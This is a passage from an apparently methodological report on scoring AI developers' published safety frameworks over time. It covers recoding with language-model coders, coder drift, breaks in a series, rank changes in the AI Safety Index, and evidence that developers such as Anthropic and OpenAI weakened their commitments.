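| Average of the two that came later | 0 | 60 |
| Average of all ten | 40 | 48 |

The developer now covers more ground, and its promises on the original subjects are weaker. A single series would hide one of these facts.

Coders need evidence to decide which criteria existed at a given time. Meta's 2025 text covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and its 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. Scoring the 2025 text on loss of control would not be anachronistic, because OpenAI's Beta framework already had a threshold in 2023 for models that could survive and replicate on their own. By March 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had also criticised Meta's framework for covering only misuse. Meta chose this narrow focus deliberately,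 saying it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of a wide range of theoretical risks.

Published guidance can help to date criteria. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, sets out practices for AI companies to consider, so criteria that match those practices can fairly be applied to OpenAI's Beta framework, published two months later. Anthropic's version 1.0 is harder to score this way because it appeared in September 2023, before the UK guidance and any other framework. Few criteria had been published by then, so a separate score based on them would use very few criteria. For that version, it is better to publish only the score on all current criteria, with a note explaining why.

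### Keeping the earlier scores

Recoding can also erase the record if the new scores replace the old ones. Readers then can't check what the researchers reported in 2024 or see what a journalist or official relied on at the time. Researchers could remove an embarrassing result this way without meaning to hide it.

The solution is to publish each recoded series as a new dated edition and leave the earlier editions online. Economists similarly keep successive GDP estimates for the same year, because someone studying a past decision needs the figure officials had at the time.

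METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the contents of the frameworks, has dated editions. The March 2025 edition is still available alongside the December 2025 one. Both cover twelve developers, but they describe different texts. The March entry for OpenAI gives no version number, though it must refer to the Beta version, because version 2 came out in April. The December edition names the version.

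Zhu keeps the codes from every stage of the study in one published file, with notes on the changes. Readers can run the accompanying program on an earlier set of codes to reproduce its results. Zhu also promises to log any later correction with its date, the affected row and the reason.

### One set of texts, coded repeatedly

Thanks to this record, outsiders can see how much the results changed when only the coding did. The work went through six stages:

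1. The Claude model's first pass.
2. Zhu's review, which changed 4 outcome codes (such as retained or weakened) and 56 codes for how the developer had announced the change. The spot-check covered 45 commitments and changed one.
3. The model's three re-runs.
4. Zhu's re-examination of the 249 commitments on which any re-run disagreed with the existing codes, which changed 125 announcement codes.
5. The blind recoding of those 249, after which Zhu changed 37 more rows.
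6. The coding of the fifty-commitment sample by two further models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The table follows three of the study's results through these stages. The last column comes from Zhu's comparison of prose accounts with itemised ones.

| Codes | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.071 |
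| After stage 4 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| After stage 5 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The lenient rate fell by 23 points although no framework or changelog had changed. Most of the drop came from stage 4, which moved 80 commitments from silent to partially announced. The strict rate barely changed because it counts both categories as silent. A measure is therefore much more stable between codings when it doesn't depend on a distinction that coders find difficult.

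The test in the last column is sensitive because it uses eight revisions, three of them described in prose. Zhu counted how many of the 56 ways to pick three revisions out of eight would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. The count went from 4 to 13 and then to 7.

The agreement figures are again values of Krippendorff's alpha and show where coders differ. The last column covers only commitments that coders had to classify as announced, partially announced or silent.

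| Comparison | Material or not | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three re-runs with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Three re-runs with the final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind recoding of the 249 disputed commitments with the stage 4 codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
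| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The 0.43 figure looks worse than it is. The two codings agreed on 93% of those commitments, but nearly all of them were material changes, so chance would have produced high agreement. The disputed commitments are also the hardest because of how they were selected.

On announcements, the models still agree more with one another than with the final codes, even though Zhu's re-examination of the disputed commitments brought the codes closer to the three re-runs. The 50-commitment sample is a more independent check, but only 33 of its commitments required the three-way choice, so the 95% range for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 0.30 to 0.82.

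No independent human coded any of the texts. Zhu had a hypothesis to test, and the Claude models may make the same mistakes as one another, so a second person might disagree with Zhu and all the models.

The results are more encouraging for scoring commitment strength than for measuring disclosure. Agreement on whether a commitment had changed materially, and in which direction, was high in every comparison except the one limited to disputed cases. Weakenings fell only from 77% to 75% of changes to existing commitments. However, Zhu's codes describe changes, and coders may agree less when they have to give each commitment a strength level.

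### Coders that change or disappear

Human coders drift. They may become stricter with experience, and new people join the team with their own reading of the rules, as SaferAI's scores for internal audit showed. Language models also drift. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists what may change over time, including the prompt, the model version, its settings and the way the provider runs it. A provider can change some of these without the researcher noticing. *Breaking the Silence* (2023) warned that the same prompt could give different results months later if the company had retrained the model since.

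Eventually the provider retires the model. A team can sometimes ask a former colleague to rescore a few texts, but according to *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), no successor can reproduce a retired model's behaviour. The paper recommends comparing the model with an open-weight one, which anyone can download and keep. If their results are statistically indistinguishable, other researchers can still check the coding after the first model is gone. A framework team could run the same open-weight model in every wave alongside its preferred model. The open-weight model would fall behind newer ones, but it would score both old and new frameworks, so the coder would stay the same.

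The more direct test is to recode a fixed sample in each wave. *OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software research, gives the example of a sample of 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have coded with substantial agreement. Whenever the model, the prompt or the settings change, the researcher runs the model on the sample again and checks how well its labels match the experts' and how often it uses each label.

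*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds that researchers should freeze the sample and record its hash at the start. Its example log tracks Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, between a model and human coders. Kappa falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which passes, and then to 0.53 after a change in numerical precision, which triggers a warning. A technical setting can thus affect agreement more than a new version of the model.

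Agreement alone can miss a shift in one direction, so it matters to check how often the model uses each label. Suppose the old model rated 60 of the 100 commitments in the fixed sample as binding, and the new model rates 14 of the 100 differently. Agreement is 86% whichever way the ratings changed, but the number rated binding falls to 46 if all 14 lost that rating and stays at 60 if seven lost it and seven gained it.

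| | Changed to binding | Changed to not binding | Binding under the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disagreement | 7 | 7 | 60 |
| A stricter model | 2 | 12 | 50 |

The models code 86 commitments the same way in both cases, but in the second case the share of all commitments coded as binding drops by ten points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The team should conclude that the new model is stricter and recode all past versions with it before comparing them with the latest ones.

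Recoding everything with the new model makes the series consistent, but only the fixed sample, with its human codes, can help the team judge which model codes the texts more accurately. Zhu's fifty commitments would be a good start because they cover all twelve version pairs and every type of outcome, and the coding instructions are public, but human coders still need to code them. As with invented passages, the team should keep the human codes for part of any sample unpublished.

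## Reporting a break in the series

A break is a point in a series where the scores before it are not directly comparable with the scores after it. It always comes from a change in how frameworks are scored. A new version of a framework never causes a break by itself, however thoroughly the developer has rewritten it, because the series is meant to record changes in the text.

### When to declare a break

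For each new wave, a team can work through four cases in order and stop at the first that applies:

1. **Continue** the series if the codebook, the documents admitted and the coders' reading of the rules are all unchanged. The team can check the coders' reading by rescoring a few old texts.
2. **Continue** it if the team has recoded every past text under the current codebook. A text that no longer exists leaves a gap.
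3. **Link** the two parts if an overlap set supports a conversion. Publish the conversion error and mark every converted score as an estimate.
4. **Declare a break** otherwise. Draw no line across it, and don't calculate a difference, average or percentage change from scores on both sides.

The rule applies to each series separately, so a frozen core of criteria can continue while the total breaks. Applied to the scores discussed so far, it gives these results:

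| Series | What changed in the measuring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI totals, 2024 to 2025 | Documents admitted | Break |
| SaferAI totals, two editions of the 2025 wave | Coders' reading of a few criteria | Continue, with an error of about a point |
| SaferAI scores for internal audit, the same two editions | Coders' reading | Break |
| AI Safety Index overall scores, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Two new indicators and a different panel | Break |
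| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 | Indicators | Break |
| Zhu's tallies of changes | Codes, but for every version pair | Continue |

The rule puts a break in most of the comparisons readers want to make. But so few frameworks have been published that a team can usually avoid case 4 by recoding, and anyone can still compare the wording of two versions directly when the scores have a break.

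### The break flag in official statistics

Central banks and statistical offices exchange data in a format called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), in which each value can have a one-letter status code. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) defines a "time series break" as an observation whose content or methodology differs from that of the previous one. Several of these status codes also suit framework scores.

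| Code | Meaning in SDMX | Possible use for framework scores |
|---|---|---|
| B | Time series break | The first wave under a revised codebook, without recoding or conversion |
| D | Definition differs slightly, without causing a break | A wave after a small clarification of the codebook |
| E | Estimated value, including back-casts (estimates of past values) | An old score converted to the new scale |
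| K | Data included in another category | A provision that has moved to a companion document |
| Q | Missing value, suppressed | A redacted provision |

Teams that often make small changes to their codebooks can use SDMX code D instead of flagging a break at every wave. SDMX reserves the code for "slight deviations" but does not define "slight". A team could rescore a few old framework texts under the adjusted rules and use D only if the scores change by no more than ordinary coding error.

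Users of SDMX data can assume that a value without a flag is normal, so omitting the break flag implies that nothing unusual happened. A framework team should put the flag in its own column of the data file, because a footnote is lost when someone copies the numbers into a chart.

### The Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International, an organisation that campaigns against corruption, has published the Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. The index combines surveys and assessments by other institutions into a score for how corrupt each country's public sector seems to experts and businesspeople.

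Through 2011, the Corruption Perceptions Index used each country's rank in the source surveys rather than its score. Suppose a survey gave a country 50 points two years in a row, but two lower-scoring countries overtook it in the second year. Its rank would fall by two places, lowering its index score even though its survey score had not changed. Transparency International (2011) therefore told readers that the index was "not designed to allow for country scores to be compared over time".

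Transparency International changed its method in 2012. Its *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012* (2012) explained that the index would now use the raw scores, on a new scale from 0 to 100, so that a change in one country's score no longer depended on other countries. The index would also use one year of data from each source, whereas it had previously included two years of business surveys. Comparisons over time would be possible from 2013, when two editions would have used the new method.

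Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* still says readers can compare only the results from 2012 onwards. They cannot compare these with the editions from 1995 to 2011, but they now have fourteen comparable editions, from 2012 to 2025.

Transparency International still rescales every source using the global mean and standard deviation from 2012. If it used each year's mean, corruption could get worse everywhere without lowering the average score. A framework index that graded developers against each wave's average would hide an industry-wide weakening of commitments in the same way.

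### Why ranks don't solve the problem

Comparing ranks instead of scores works when a codebook revision affects every developer equally, but revisions rarely do. If a stricter codebook took five points off every developer, the order would stay the same, so a developer that moved from sixth to fourth must have gained on its rivals.

Changing the weights alone can reorder developers whose frameworks haven't changed. In SaferAI's results, lowering the weight for governance enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic would also drop G42 from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

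Ranks also depend on who else is in the list. Transparency International warns that a country's rank can change merely because the index covers more or fewer countries. If SaferAI had left out G42, Meta would have been third. Adding Mistral to the AI Safety Index did not change any other company's rank because Mistral came last, but if it had scored 1.5, it would have pushed Meta down to fifth.

Ranks exaggerate small gaps. Only two points separate the developers in sixth and ninth place in SaferAI's results, and a developer's total can move by a point when the coders reconsider their judgements.

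### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is a good case for examining what can be concluded from a reported change in rank. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that "Meta improved to fourth from sixth, while xAI fell to seventh from fourth." Axios was following the Future of Life Institute, whose key findings listed the same moves under "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates". Axios gave the number of reviewers and indicators but did not mention that both had changed since the winter.

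| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) | +0.22 | Up 2 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | −0.24 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) | −0.11 | Up 2 |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) | −0.52 | Down 3 |

The ranks are correct. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported the same winter order, with xAI, Z.ai and Meta directly behind the top three. But the latter three companies were only 0.07 apart. If about a quarter of Meta's winter grades had been one step higher, such as a D+ instead of a D, Meta would already have been fourth.

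Meta's two-place rise doesn't show that the company improved. With its winter score of 1.10, Meta would still have ranked fourth in the summer, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that score. Alibaba Cloud also rose two places, even though its score fell.

"Meta improved" describes its safety practices only if both editions applied the same standard. Meta's grades rose in four of the six domains and fell only in current harms, which is some evidence of improvement. Transparency International uses a similar test, marking a change as statistically significant only if most of its sources reflect it. But its sources come from different institutions, while the Index's six domains share reviewers and a company survey, so agreement among them is weaker evidence. Meta answered that survey for the first time in the summer, and its score rose by slightly less than the 0.25 that a change of panel could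 produce in the earlier invented example.

The claim that xAI got worse has stronger support. Its score fell by 0.52, and its grades fell in four domains and rose in none. Part of the fall may still reflect missing evidence. xAI didn't answer the summer survey, which has sixteen questions about whistleblowing policies. Its grade for governance and accountability, the domain that covers whistleblowing, went from D to F. xAI became less transparent when it stopped answering, but its whistleblowing policy may be unchanged.

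It is safer to say that Meta and xAI were about level in the winter and that Meta was clearly ahead in the summer, by 0.67 points. This assumes only that scores are comparable within each edition, where the same panel scored both companies on the same indicators.

None of these statements is about commitment strength. The closest evidence is the Safety Frameworks domain, where Meta rose from a D+ in the winter to a C- and xAI fell from a D+ to a D. Meta's higher grade doesn't mean that its promises became firmer. The edition that ranks Meta two places higher also lists it among four companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

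### Scores of superseded texts

A score can also mislead when the text it describes is no longer in force. The March 2026 edition of SaferAI's study gives Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which version 3.0 replaced on 24 February. Stelling and colleagues explain in a footnote that version 3.0 came out after their assessment period closed. The study has no such note for Microsoft's score, which is also for a superseded version.

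Zhu advises researchers to state which version they scored and to rescore after each revision, arguing that a score for a superseded text "measures a promise the developer no longer makes". This is nearly literally true of version 2.2. Of the 69 commitments Zhu traced from it, version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and kept nine the same in substance. The next revision was much smaller, so a score for version 3.0 would have remained a fair guide to version 3.1.

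The 34% is still a valid measurement of version 2.2. A chart should show it from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic published that version, to 24 February 2026, and then leave a gap until someone scores version 3.0. Plotting it in March 2026, when the study appeared, would suggest that the largest rewrite in the policy's history had not changed the score.

Rescoring after every revision may be more than a small team can manage. Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its framework in 134 days. When Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, the researchers rescored only the affected criteria and then checked the other developers' scores for consistency. This is a sensible way to save work if the team finds the affected criteria by comparing the two texts rather than by reading the changelog.

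When a team can't keep up with framework revisions, it should at least give a cut-off date and list what it missed. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 AI Safety Index does this for models. It gives the date when evidence collection stopped and names four models released after that, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. A similar note for framework versions would take one line per developer.

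### A minimum record for each score

Most of the problems above are easy to spot if a few facts accompany each score. The table lists these facts and fills them in for Anthropic's score of 34%.

| Field | Anthropic's score in the March 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Score | 34% (26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions) |
| Text version | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| Date of the text | 14 May 2025; superseded 24 February 2026 |
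| Hash of the file | **Not found** |
| Codebook version | 65 criteria with published checklists and weights; **no version number found** |
| Documents admitted | The policy only; the Frontier Compliance Framework excluded as less comprehensive |
| Coders | Two SaferAI researchers for the first scores, two more for review; **who scored what not found** |
| Overlap results | **None found** with the 2024 wave |
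| Error | **Not found** |
| Status flag | B (break) relative to the 2024 score |

The missing hash is the least serious gap, because Zhu's corpus has a hash for version 2.2 and a reader can probably assume that SaferAI's coders read the same file. A missing hash would matter more for Meta, because version 1.1 of its framework exists in two copies with different scopes.

A version number for the codebook would help readers tell the editions of SaferAI's study apart. Even within the March edition, the results table gives governance scores of 38% for G42 and 35% for OpenAI, while the discussion gives 42% and 39%, apparently left over from an earlier round of scoring.

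The entry for coders should also list any ties they have to the developer. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third of twelve in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this twice, and there is no sign that the tie affected the score, but a reader who sees only the ranking wouldn't know about it.

The error field is the most important one left blank. Stelling and colleagues reviewed one another's scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained. That probably improved the scores, but it left no record of how much two coders working separately would have differed. A second pair of researchers could score Anthropic's framework without seeing the first scores, which would take 65 judgements. If their total came out at 31% or 37%, readers would know not to make much of Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI.

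## Whether published commitments have weakened

Readers of these comparisons most often conclude that AI developers have weakened their published safety commitments. Zhu's tracing of individual commitments, SaferAI's scores for revised frameworks and the judgement of the AI Safety Index's reviewers all point towards weakening. But the results differ a lot between developers, and nobody has yet measured how much the overall strength of the frameworks has changed.

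### Changes to individual commitments

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve version pairs. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Weakenings in this broad sense were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions were Meta's revision (11 of 24 changes), Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 (6 of 16) and xAI's revision between August and December 2025 (1 of 4).

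The result survives several changes to the calculation.

| Calculation | Weakenings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve pairs | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Without Anthropic | 127 of 189 | 67% |
| Without Google DeepMind | 207 of 267 | 78% |
| Without mixed changes | 177 of 252 | 70% |
| Mixed changes counted as strengthened | 177 of 306 | 58% |
| Average of the twelve pairs' own shares | | 69% |

Leaving out any other single developer gives a figure between 67% and 78%. The rows on mixed changes matter because Zhu's codebook counts every mixed change as a weakening. Counting them all as strengthenings would be just as arbitrary, but weakenings would still be the majority.

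The 75% covers only commitments that changed. The next table, calculated from Zhu's counts, also includes those that stayed the same in substance. For developers with several version pairs, the table adds the counts together, so the same commitment can be counted more than once.

| Developer | Old commitments | Unchanged | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
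| Anthropic | 142 | 25 | 14 | 103 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 41 | 9 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 33 | 16 | 23 | 19 |
| Meta | 49 | 25 | 13 | 11 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 40 | 27 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Naver | 17 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| xAI | 175 | 109 | 23 | 43 | 22 |
| **All** | **536** | **230** | **76** | **230** | **173** |

Of the old commitments, 43% stayed the same and 43% became weaker. The claim that developers have weakened their commitments fits some companies much better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI each weakened, removed or relocated 73% of theirs, compared with 22% to 32% for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The figure for Naver was 65%, but it is based on only 17 commitments from a summary page.

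The twelve pairs also leave out some revisions, including Anthropic's change from version 2.1 to 2.2 and Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0. Both weakened some commitments. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security requirements against insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state, and that Google DeepMind dropped its fixed schedule for evaluations and its target date for putting mitigations in place.

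### Why a count of changes is not a change in level

Counting changes gives each one the same weight. Suppose two frameworks each have ten commitments, all scored at 0.5 out of 1. Both developers weaken three commitments and strengthen one, so weakenings make up 75% of the changes in both frameworks, however much each score moved.

| | Three weakened commitments | One strengthened commitment | Average before | Average after |
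|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | Lose 0.1 each | Gains 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Second framework | Lose 0.5 each | Gains 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The first framework became slightly stronger and the second much weaker. Zhu records the direction of each change but not its size, so the 75% could fit either result. A count also gives a promise to stop training the same weight as a promise to review a document every six months.

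A 50% baseline is not natural either, since, as Zhu notes, no theory predicts that developers will strengthen and weaken commitments equally often. A commitment that originally used "will" already has the top-ranked verb, so any change to its verb must weaken it. Frameworks that began with many firm promises therefore had more room to weaken than to strengthen.

New commitments are the biggest complication. Zhu reports the 173 additions separately. Counting them all as strengthenings would give 249 strengthenings and 230 weakenings, and the share of weakenings would fall from 75% to 48%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI would still have more weakenings than strengthenings and additions combined, by 103 to 62 and 30 to 12. Meta would have 11 weakenings and 70 strengthenings or additions.

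That calculation is too generous to developers. Zhu's tally doesn't grade the strength of new commitments, so an addition can be as weak as "we may consider". Some additions partly replace something the developer removed. Many may also be due to California's Act, which lists subjects that a framework must cover. The six revisions completed after the Act took effect contain 121 of the 173 additions, although Meta alone made 57 of those 121.

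Still, leaving out additions judges developers too harshly. A developer that makes its first promises about models escaping human control has taken on a new commitment, even if it loosened an old one in the same revision. The count can show what happened to old promises, but scores are needed to assess whole frameworks.

### Two versions under one codebook

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI re-scored the revised frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI with the same codebook, which is the closest available measurement of how changes to a framework's text affect its score. The table gives the main changes and the criteria on which the developers lost points.

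| Revision | Older text | Newer text | Criteria with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Lists what monitoring after release draws on, including misuse attempts and continued testing | Mentions only "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| | Safety cases "will be updated" | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| | Names three councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" | Committee advising management |
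| | Gives more precise capability thresholds | Gives broader definitions | Definition of thresholds; risk tolerance |
| | Has no provision on competitors' risk | Allows the added risk relative to competitors to inform deployment | Risk tolerance |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Promises that outside red teams will test its safeguards | Says xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks of safeguards; outside replication of evaluations; external audit |
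| | Promises to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" | Procedures for incidents; information sharing |

These changes weakened the commitments, and several replaced "will" with "may". Stelling and colleagues' comparison gives the direction of each effect, but the study's full table of scores covers only the newer texts. The weights can still be used to estimate how much the total scores could have changed. The next table assumes that each of Google DeepMind's four affected criteria was one step higher on SaferAI's scale before the revision.

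| Criterion | Assumed old score | New score | Weight in the total | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of safeguards | 75% | 50% | 2.0% | −0.50 |
| Definition of thresholds | 50% | 25% | 2.2% | −0.55 |
| Risk tolerance | 25% | 10% | 2.3% | −0.35 |
| Committee advising management | 25% | 10% | 0.8% | −0.13 |

The total would have fallen by about 1.5 points. Under the same assumption, xAI's total would have fallen by about one point. The company's weaker promise on outside testing of safeguards might not have affected that total, because SaferAI counts the score for outside verification only if it is higher than the score for the developer's own measures.

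Google DeepMind's revision also improved the framework by adding harmful manipulation in version 3.0, and the developer now scores 75% for covering the main risks. If it had scored 50% before, that change would have added 1.25 points and offset most of the loss. Zhu codes 17 of the 23 changes to existing commitments in the same revision as weakenings, so a framework's total on a broad scale can hardly move even when most changes to its commitments weaken them.

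The re-scoring has other limits as evidence of a general trend:

- It covers only two developers.
- xAI's February text was a draft, and a company that softens a draft before adopting it has retreated less than one that softens a policy already in force.
- Stelling and colleagues list changes that lowered the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind across earlier versions too, but have no matching list of changes that raised scores.
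- They still name Google DeepMind's three councils as a strength in their company summary, although version 3.0 no longer names them.

Zhu's results aren't fully independent confirmation either, because Zhu used several of SaferAI's examples, including the safety cases and the councils, to calibrate the coding. The two studies were therefore likely to agree about those changes.

### The reviewers' statement

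In its 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

The statement concerns the commitment that matters most to many readers, which would be easy to miss among hundreds of others in a count of changes. But the statement groups together four quite different revisions.

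| Developer | What changed | How well it fits the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A missing safeguard no longer triggers a halt by itself, and the promise to delay depends on competitors | Well |
| Meta | A high-risk model can now go on release with strong safeguards | Partly, since this change concerns release and not training |
| Google DeepMind | The framework no longer mentions putting development or deployment on hold | Partly, since the older text only described this as a possible response |
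| OpenAI | The rule for Critical models now includes the word "halt", but the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards | Unclear, since the change is mixed |

Similarly, the institute calls on Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pause commitments, but makes no such recommendation to OpenAI or Meta.

Seven reviewers graded whole domains and could weight each indicator as they chose. There is therefore no separate grade for pause commitments to compare with the winter edition. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to check the statement against the published texts, which support it most clearly for Anthropic.

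The institute credits five developers with publishing fuller frameworks, but criticises some of these for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. This is consistent with Zhu's counts, in which developers loosened many old promises and added new ones.

### Weakening or adaptation

Developers and some researchers instead see the revisions as corrections of early mistakes. Developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience applying one. Anthropic said it intended version 3.0 to contain "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable. Naver announced that it had replaced its single performance-based criterion, which included the sixfold rule, with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions.

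The score should fall if the new promise is weaker, even when the old one was badly calibrated. A company that replaces an unrealistic promise with one it will keep may have become more trustworthy while binding itself less.

Stelling and colleagues note that a developer might improve its internal processes while simplifying its public text, or do the opposite. If so, a lower score would still be correct for the published commitment, but it would be weak evidence of how safely the company operates.

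Much of the disagreement comes from what people expect frameworks to do. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks as tools for learning and frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. Flexible wording suits a company still working out how to manage new risks, but it makes it hard for a regulator or journalist to show that the company broke its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are closer to tools for learning, while recent laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account.

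The timing of a revision is some evidence of which reading fits it. A change is more suspicious if it removes a duty just before the duty would apply. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model that required it. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the cyber ones in tests in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, had no such thresholds.

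Neither case proves a motive. A company learns most about whether a rule is workable when it first has to apply it, so corrections may cluster around releases. OpenAI also made its Critical cyber threshold easier to trigger, which tightened the commitment by making the company's duties begin sooner.

### What would settle the question

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened most of the commitments in their earlier frameworks, but not that every developer's framework is less binding overall than before.

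Coders would need to score the strength of each traced commitment before and after the revision, and of each new commitment. Zhu's published coding sheet already contains the wording they would score. They would need at most 1,245 scores, two for each of the 536 old commitments and one for each of the 173 additions. Removed commitments would need only one, because they score zero after the revision. The coders would also have to decide in advance how much more a promise to halt training matters than a promise about paperwork. At least one coder should be a person other than Zhu.

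To show whether commitments have weakened, SaferAI would need to publish complete scores for the older texts next to those for the newer ones, including the criteria that improved. Scoring Google DeepMind's version 2.0 and xAI's February draft would take 130 judgements. Doing the same for the other five developers with more than one version would show whether the pattern is general. A separate total for criteria about firmness would stop longer descriptions from offsetting weaker promises in the overall score.

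The panel's reviewers would need to identify the passages they compared and grade the old and new pause clauses separately, ideally without knowing which came first. Agreement among them would be more convincing if the panel included a few people who are sceptical of catastrophic AI risk.

Comparing scores over time would not show whether a weaker promise was a reasonable correction. To assess that, an outside auditor could apply both versions of a framework to each model the developer has built since the revision, using the developer's internal test results. If both versions required the same safeguards and decisions, the revision has not yet mattered in practice. If the older version required a delay and the developer went ahead under the newer one, the auditor could then examine whether the safeguards in place were good enough to justify going ahead.
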